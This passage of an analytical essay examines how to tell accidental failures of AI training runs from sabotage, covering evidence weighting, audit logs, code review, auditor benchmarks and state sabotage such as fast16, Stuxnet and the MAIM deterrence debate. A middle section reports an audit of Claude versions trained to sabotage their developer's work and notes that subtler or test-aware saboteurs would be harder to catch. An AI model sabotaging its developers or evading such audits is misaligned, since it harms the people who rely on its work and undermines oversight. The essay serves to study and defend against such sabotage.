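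Motive is usually weak evidence on its own. If half of saboteurs and a tenth of innocent staff had a visible grievance, finding that a suspect had one would multiply the odds of guilt by 5. The pattern of damage can be stronger evidence. Hardware faults should affect projects roughly in proportion to the computing time they use. If one project used 10% of the GPU time and there were four faults in a month, the probability that all four would hit that project by chance would be 1 in 10,000. Investigators would have to check that the project doesn't use unusual code that could cause the faults, and count how many projects could have produced an equally striking pattern, before treating this as evidence of malice.

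Altered records are often the strongest evidence of intent, because hardware faults and coding mistakes rarely produce a consistent false story. The English doctor Harold Shipman, who was later convicted of 15 murders, came under suspicion because so many of his patients died, but a police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police then learned that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour. They went on to find that he had given lethal doses of sedatives to healthy patients and changed their medical records to make them look ill.

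In the Lu case, several kinds of evidence indicated intent. His employer had reduced his responsibilities and system access in 2018, which gave him a motive. He had named the lockout code with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which refers to the company's list of user accounts. On the day he had to return his laptop, he permanently deleted encrypted data. The Justice Department also reports that he had searched for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

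That was a comparatively easy case for investigators, since hardly anyone accidentally writes code that shuts down a company when one employee's account disappears. Engineers often choose a bad learning rate or introduce a gradient error by mistake. Deletion is also weaker evidence of intent when the damage could be a mistake, because an engineer who accidentally wasted a month of computing time might want to hide that too.

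Multiplying the likelihood ratios of separate findings is valid only if the findings are independent under each explanation. In the example, two independent findings with ratios of 20 and 10 would raise the probability of sabotage from 1% to 67%. But a suspicious sign-in and a suspicious command from the same session are largely one finding, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence for sabotage.

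### What secure logs and code approval add

Logs help to establish intent only if the suspect couldn't have rewritten them. A secure system promptly sends each entry to separate storage run by different administrators, where staff can add entries but not change or delete them. It can also chain the entries with hashes, as some recomputation schemes do. Investigators can then trust that an old entry is unaltered, but they can't be sure it was true when recorded, particularly if the saboteur controlled the machine that produced it.

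Thorough logs can help clear innocent staff as well as expose saboteurs, because finding nothing suspicious in them is evidence against sabotage. Suppose 80% of saboteurs would leave a suspicious trace in thorough logs, and 5% of innocent people would leave one by coincidence. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.2, so it cuts the odds of sabotage by a factor of nearly five. If the logs are so poor that only 10% of saboteurs would leave a trace, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, and finding nothing barely changes the odds.

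Companies can't have people read all these records, so they use software to look for suspicious entries. Its alarms are unreliable because attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are break-ins. If a detector caught both break-ins and gave a false alarm on only one event in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it gave a false alarm on one event in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

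Axelsson also cites research on operators in power stations and mills suggesting that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He expects security staff to start ignoring such a system even if they have time to check every alarm. For training runs, it seems better to keep comprehensive logs for use after a confirmed anomaly and reserve automatic alarms for events with few innocent causes, such as an attempt to edit the logs.

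Under two-person approval, one person writes a change to the training code, another reviews it, and the system runs only approved code. A single malicious employee or stolen account can then sabotage the code only if the reviewer misses the harm. Reviewers do miss things, since bugs reach production in code that several people have read.

Requiring approval for code changes creates evidence about intent, because the author has to explain the purpose of a change before anyone knows it has caused harm. If damage appears later, investigators can compare that explanation with what the code does. A change described as cleanup that actually alters the training mathematics is harder to explain innocently than an openly proposed new formula that worked badly, though the author may still have misunderstood the code.

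A rule that changes must be reviewed has to cover settings, data lists and library versions as well as the main program, because a change to any of them can spoil a run. Emergency fixes are the usual exception, but a company that allows many of them will find it hard to treat an unreviewed change as suspicious.

### How well auditors recognise sabotaged code

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested how well auditors could detect sabotage by reading code. Its 2026 benchmark contains the codebases of nine machine-learning experiments in honest and altered versions. Human and AI auditors judged how likely each version was to contain sabotage.

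Auditors reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of about 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. This means an auditor gives a randomly chosen altered codebase a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one about 77% of the time.

This is much better than guessing but too weak to settle a case. Assume, for illustration, that the suspicion scores of honest and sabotaged codebases follow normal curves of equal width. An auditor who wrongly flags 5% of honest codebases would then catch about 27% of sabotaged ones, so a sabotaged codebase is about 5.4 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. If 1 codebase in 100 is sabotaged, a flag raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to only about 5%.

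The auditors often found it harder to decide whether an oddity was intentional than to notice it. That would make sense if honest research code is full of shortcuts and unexplained settings. If a codebase has 20 honest oddities and one planted one, an auditor who finds all 21 still has to work out which was planted, and that requires knowing how often competent researchers make each of these mistakes.

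The result also suggests that auditors should not always wait to determine intent. If an oddity changes the results in a way the written method doesn't justify, the team should correct it, whoever put it there. Auditors in the benchmark had only the code, but a company investigating its own staff can also check the change history and talk to the author and reviewer.

### When the suspect is an AI model

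The suspect may also be an AI agent that wrote some of the training code. Investigators can give an agent the same task thousands of times and read what it writes while working, which they cannot do with an engineer.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested whether its usual audit of a new model would detect a saboteur. Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions had no such training. An automated agent put all five through about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor, who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to review the results.

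The auditor identified all five correctly. He estimated a more than 97% chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company, and less than 50% for each benign model. The automated agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always recorded the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its averages obscured this evidence because they covered thousands of conversations, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

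The test was easier than a real investigation because Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to hide what they were doing, and some stated their intention outright. They expect much more difficulty with a model whose harmful actions look like honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Three out of five models were also saboteurs, a far higher share than anyone would expect in practice. If the auditor had started from even odds, a 97% probability of sabotage would imply evidence about 32 times more likely with sabotage than without it. With a starting probability of 1 in 100, the same evidence would raise the probability to only 25%. An explicit statement of intent is probably much stronger evidence than that, but a subtle saboteur wouldn't provide one.

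For subtle cases, the audit suggests that comparing a model's flaw rates across different developers' tasks is more promising. The researchers had another model grade the saboteurs' and benign models' work for small flaws that might indicate sabotage. The grader found such flaws even in the benign models' work, so a single flaw was weak evidence of intent. But the saboteurs generally had a larger gap than the benign models between their flaw rates on Anthropic's tasks and on other tasks. A model that is merely incompetent should make mistakes about as often on both, as long as the tasks are equally difficult.

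Detecting a small difference in flaw rates takes many trials. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 12% from 10%, investigators would need about 3,800 tasks of each kind. They could give that many to an AI model, though not to a human employee. The test works only if the model can't tell the test tasks from real ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that their automated auditors don't yet carry out this kind of investigation effectively.

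### Acting without knowing

Most of the urgent technical steps don't depend on proof of intent. Engineers can isolate the suspect machines, remove the disputed code and rerun the affected stretch of training from the last verified checkpoint. A corrupted checkpoint is worth discarding whatever the cause, and waiting for proof would let the damage spread into more updates.

Steps that affect people are different, because their value depends on whether the person is guilty. Let p be the probability of sabotage, B the benefit of acting if the suspicion is right, and C the cost if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when:

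p · B > (1 − p) · C

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) · B shows that the odds of sabotage must exceed C/B. At a 17% probability of sabotage, the odds are about 1 to 5, so suspending an engineer's permission to change the training code makes sense if the harm to an innocent engineer is less than a fifth of the damage the suspension could prevent. A short suspension, applied to everyone with the same access, might well pass this test. A dismissal or criminal complaint at the same probability would be wrong about five times out of six.

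Precautions have drawbacks too. If engineers roll back six hours of work at every incident and incidents occur every eight days, they lose about 3% of their computing time. A less reliable alarm would waste much more. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting allows more evidence to accumulate, but it suits training only if the run's earlier checkpoints are safe.

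Rolling back can also destroy evidence. Restarting a machine clears its memory, and reinstalling its software may erase the only copy of an altered library. Engineers should copy the damaged checkpoint, the logs and, where possible, the machine's state before they repair anything. A repair can also hide the symptom being investigated, as happened when ByteDance restarted a faulty GPU.

The worst harm from mistaking an accident for sabotage falls on innocent people. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) recounts how Lucia de Berk, a nurse, was arrested in 2001, sentenced to life in prison, and found innocent nine years after her arrest. An engineer wrongly accused of sabotage is less likely to go to prison but could lose their career. Such an accusation would also discourage colleagues from reporting their own mistakes, and unreported mistakes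 are harder to tell from sabotage.

Green and colleagues recommend blinding to protect investigations from bias. A toxicologist can test samples without knowing which patients the suspect treated. Likewise, an engineer can classify anomalies without knowing whose jobs they affected, and a reviewer can judge a code change without seeing the author's name. If they know who is involved, their suspicion of that person influences which failures they count as suspicious, and the resulting count seems to confirm it.

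Investigators should also consult people outside the affected team. Green and colleagues warn that hospital managers may find it easier to blame one bad employee than their own staffing decisions. A manager who skipped hardware tests or rushed a code review has a similar reason to blame sabotage, while one who gave a saboteur access may prefer to blame a faulty chip.

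## Sabotage between states when the damage looks like bad luck

A company that suspects one of its own engineers can check sign-ins, read the code history and question the reviewer. If the saboteur works for a foreign government, the victim can't get most of that evidence and may have little to examine except the damage. Two operations that experts link to Iran's nuclear programme give some idea of how such sabotage works and how long it can go unnoticed.

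### fast16: the same wrong answer on every machine

*fast16* (2026), an analysis by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes malware of the same name that changed the results of engineering calculations. Most malware steals data or disables computers instead. The main parts of fast16 carry build dates from July and August 2005.

The malware copied itself across a local network through file shares with weak administrator passwords, avoiding machines where it found certain security products. It could then install a driver that inspected programs as Windows read them from disk and altered some of the instructions in the ones it targeted before they were loaded into memory. SentinelLABS ran the driver's matching rules against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The best candidates for the intended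 targets were LS-DYNA, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, which engineers use for structural analysis, and MOHID, which models water.

The changes happened in memory, so the program file on disk stayed intact, and checking its hash on a clean computer would have revealed nothing wrong. Similarly, in training, a hash of the approved code does not establish which instructions the processors carried out.

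A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added a similar program, AUTODYN. The malware did nothing until the program simulated a high-explosive detonation and the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec says uranium reaches that density only when an implosion bomb compresses it. In LS-DYNA, the malware then scaled down the stress values that represent pressure, by a share that grew steadily with the density ρ:

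share of the true value = 1 − 0.99 · (ρ − 30)/30

The program would give 97% of the true value at a density of 31 and 90% at 33, with no jump at 30 to attract attention. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual, according to journalist Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. By the formula, the reduction stays in that range up to a density of about 31.5. Symantec is less sure that the change would go unnoticed, because altering one output but not related ones produces inconsistencies that an expert might spot.

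An engineer who doubted a result could have rerun the simulation, but the malware would have altered the new result in the same way. Running it on a second computer would normally expose the error. SentinelLABS argues that the malware spread across the network partly to prevent this, by making every machine in a facility give the same wrong answer.

ByteDance's SDCHunter has the same weakness when every replica runs the same altered software. Symantec found that fast16 stayed inside the local network, so checking a result on one computer outside that network would have been better than checking it on every other computer inside.

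Symantec found alterations tailored to as many as ten versions of the simulation software, and the attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec raises the possibility that the engineers noticed odd results, blamed the newer version and went back to the older one, and that the attackers then added support for it. Engineers who suspected a software bug would switch back in this way.

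### What remains disputed about fast16

The main clue to the origin of fast16 is a US National Security Agency (NSA) list that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in 2017. The list was guidance for NSA operators on how to react to other drivers they might find on a target's computer. The comment beside fast16 was "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the NSA considered the malware friendly, but not necessarily that the NSA wrote it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it probably American, while Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely source.

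Albright believes the target was Iran, though he cannot rule out North Korea or possibly Syria. US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, two years before the build dates. Israeli and German intelligence agencies have long maintained that Iran resumed the work in 2005. Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, mainly as computer simulation, which would have made the simulations an attractive target.

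Analysts also disagree about what the victims saw. Zero Day reports that the false data made successful designs look like failures. Symantec's report leaves open whether the engineers saw false failures, false successes or unexplained anomalies. In Symantec's test, the altered program compressed the material more than it should have. In *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published before Symantec's, Reversemode guesses that the aim was to make a material look stronger than it was. Nobody has published evidence from the victims' side, so the delay the sabotage caused, if any, is unknown.

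A copy of the malware had been on VirusTotal, a public site for scanning suspicious files, since 2017, but almost no scanner flagged it. Estimates of how often states sabotage computations are therefore based on the few cases that somebody happened to recognise.

### Stuxnet

Zero Day attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. In 2007 a Dutch agent installed the malware at Natanz, where Iran used centrifuges to enrich uranium. It damaged centrifuges by raising the pressure inside them and making them spin out of control, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

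Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges at Natanz a little at a time, so that engineers couldn't pin down the cause. Destroying them all at once would have been obvious sabotage. Machines that spin this fast sometimes break on their own, and the screens showed normal readings, so engineers could reasonably blame a bad part or poor assembly. Stuxnet went undetected for three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and crashed other computers. Van Dine recalls in *After Stuxnet* that its discovery in 2010 caused alarm around the world.

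The sabotage kept causing harm after it was discovered in 2010. Iranian engineers had previously mistaken it for breakdowns, but Zero Day describes how they then suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong. This meant they risked blaming sabotage for ordinary breakdowns.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed that states could use the threat of sabotage to restrain one another's AI projects. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

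The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might be able to dominate every other state. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from seeking sole control. Under MAIM, states threaten to act first, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

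The possible attacks escalate from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives some intermediate steps, such as secretly hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It also estimates how likely the whole pattern is, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The product is about 25%. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that even someone who takes the idea seriously thinks it depends on several uncertain steps.

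### Delay without a message

Quiet degradation could delay a rival considerably. Suppose again that a developer with a single full-size run forecasts a loss of 2.00, with a typical error of 0.02. Sabotage that raises the loss by 0.02 would set off a 5% alarm only about a quarter of the time. Assume also that 1.70 of the loss is unavoidable, and that the rest shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.15. The developer would then need this many times as much computing power to make up the damage:

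(0.32/0.30)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.54

If its computing power doubles every six months, that takes nearly four months. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer with clean reference runs would notice far smaller damage than this. Still, sabotage that passes for a slightly disappointing run could give the saboteur useful time. Zero Day describes fast16 and Stuxnet as ways to slow Iran down until it returned to negotiations.

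Deterrence, however, requires the victim to change its plans because of what it expects to happen. Let V be the value a government places on finishing its project, C the cost of the project, and q the probability, in the government's own estimate, that sabotage will stop it. The government will go ahead if:

(1 − q) · V > C

If success is worth 20 times the cost, the threat deters only when q is above 95%. Sabotage that looks like bad luck makes failure more likely without raising q. The victim blames the learning rate or the chips, fixes what it can and trains again. Repeated failures might eventually discourage it, as Albright thinks fast16 could have done, but it would give up because the project seemed too hard, without learning that a rival objected.

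Hendrycks and Khoja reply to a related criticism that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", since the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace an attack. This is convincing about the attacker's identity, because a government that knows somebody is sabotaging its runs has reason to expect more sabotage, even if it cannot say who is responsible. But it does have to know that the runs were sabotaged. Elsewhere, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if other communication fails, states can use early attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival recognises the attack and can work out which line it crossed.

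A state could get round this by sabotaging a run secretly and then telling the victim. It might not even need to sabotage anything. Delaney points out that China could merely claim to have planted backdoors in American models, which might stop the United States from trusting them for military work. Bluffing takes little effort, so the victim has reason to doubt the claim. An attacker could prove it by describing exactly what it altered, but this would help the victim repair the damage and fix the vulnerability the attacker used.

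### Blaming a rival for a broken chip

A victim that knows about the threat may also see sabotage where there is none. Suppose one government warns another to stop a training run on 100,000 GPUs. At the rate ByteDance measured, silent hardware errors alone would visibly disrupt a run of that size about every 4.9 days. The chance of at least one such disruption in the week after the warning is:

1 − e^(−7/4.9) ≈ 76%

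A failure three days after a threat adds little evidence of sabotage, though officials could easily conclude that the threat had been carried out. The threat itself justifies higher prior odds of sabotage than usual. But even if sabotage were certain to disrupt the run that week, seeing a disruption would multiply those odds by only 1/0.76, or about 1.3, because the run had a 76% chance of being disrupted that week without sabotage.

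Mistaking bad luck for sabotage could do great harm. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that in 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A spoiled training run would presumably fall well short of that threshold, but a government that thinks a rival has begun to attack its most important project may well respond in kind. The rival, knowing it has done nothing, would see the response as an unprovoked attack.

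Mistaking sabotage for an accident is also dangerous. If a state degrades a training run as a warning and the engineers just replace a GPU and continue, the attacker may think the other government understood the warning and chose to defy it. The attacker would then escalate against a government that does not know the dispute has started.

Even when sabotage is confirmed, the wrong country may be blamed. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another nation's coding style and methods. A commenter on their essay defended the paper, replying that MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI, and that physical strikes can be attributed. Missile strikes can be, but that does not help identify who is behind covert attacks, which are also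 the easiest to mistake for accidents.

### The critics' other arguments

A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney ask when a rival should act if each advance is only slightly larger than the last. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one threshold, the point at which AI systems take over AI research entirely and begin to design their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. An earlier threshold would be hard to set, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually also gets better at AI research.

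Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can deter. They say the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A blackout is also a distinct event, unlike a gradual increase in how much research AI systems do.

A state also has to see what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that counting chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms, as when the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A state may sabotage a harmless project if it overestimates its rival, or act too late if it underestimates it. Fear of being attacked first gives both states a reason to strike early. MIRI considers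 the proposed remedy of inspections circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to threaten.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least adds talks and verification. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but their reply does not explain how states that distrust each other would get the first inspection.

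Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, put the requirement in terms of time. The arrangement is stable only if:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level. Small, hidden damage to training takes months to add up, so it is a poor response to a breakout that takes weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that the final stage would last months to years, while MIRI considers a much faster one plausible.

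MIRI also doubts that sabotage achieves enough. Developers watch training closely, so they may notice interference early and return to a clean checkpoint. Even Stuxnet, by MIRI's account, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Barnett and Scher add that sabotage may stop working as each side repairs the weaknesses the other has used.

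Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a deterrent without claiming that it must stop a determined rival. They argue that the rival would have to spend heavily to protect its project, and that if it continued despite repeated attacks, it would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable case that sabotage could slow a race, but a weaker one that states would refrain from racing, which is what deterrence is supposed to achieve.

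### What better detection would settle

Deterministic training and trustworthy records would help most in avoiding mistaken blame. If engineers can replay the failed stretch and trace the mismatch to a GPU that keeps making the same error, their government has much less reason to accuse a rival. Engineers could also test some of a rival's claims of sabotage. They could easily check a claim that it altered the weights at a certain step, but a claim that it poisoned the training data would be harder to check because an exact replay would include the poisoned data.

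Better detection would also make quiet sabotage less effective. A developer that verifies its checkpoints during training loses days to an intrusion instead of months, which supports MIRI's view that degradation would not stop a determined state. Better detection would also make the target more likely to recognize sabotage meant as a warning, but the warning would be less threatening.

Detecting sabotage would not identify the attacker, because tracing an attack to a government takes intelligence work. Even if every training run were perfectly reproducible, detection would not settle disagreements about where the red lines should be, how close a rival is to superintelligence, or whether leaders would carry out their threats.

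Closing off quiet sabotage could also make open attacks more likely. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might prefer developers not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that cyberattacks stay effective and rivals have less need for missiles. Barnett and Scher say this requires security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for other states to see in and interfere. A developer would probably struggle to maintain that balance, because any group that finds a weakness left for one intelligence service can use it too. Engineers who left it open would also have even more trouble telling an attack from an accident.
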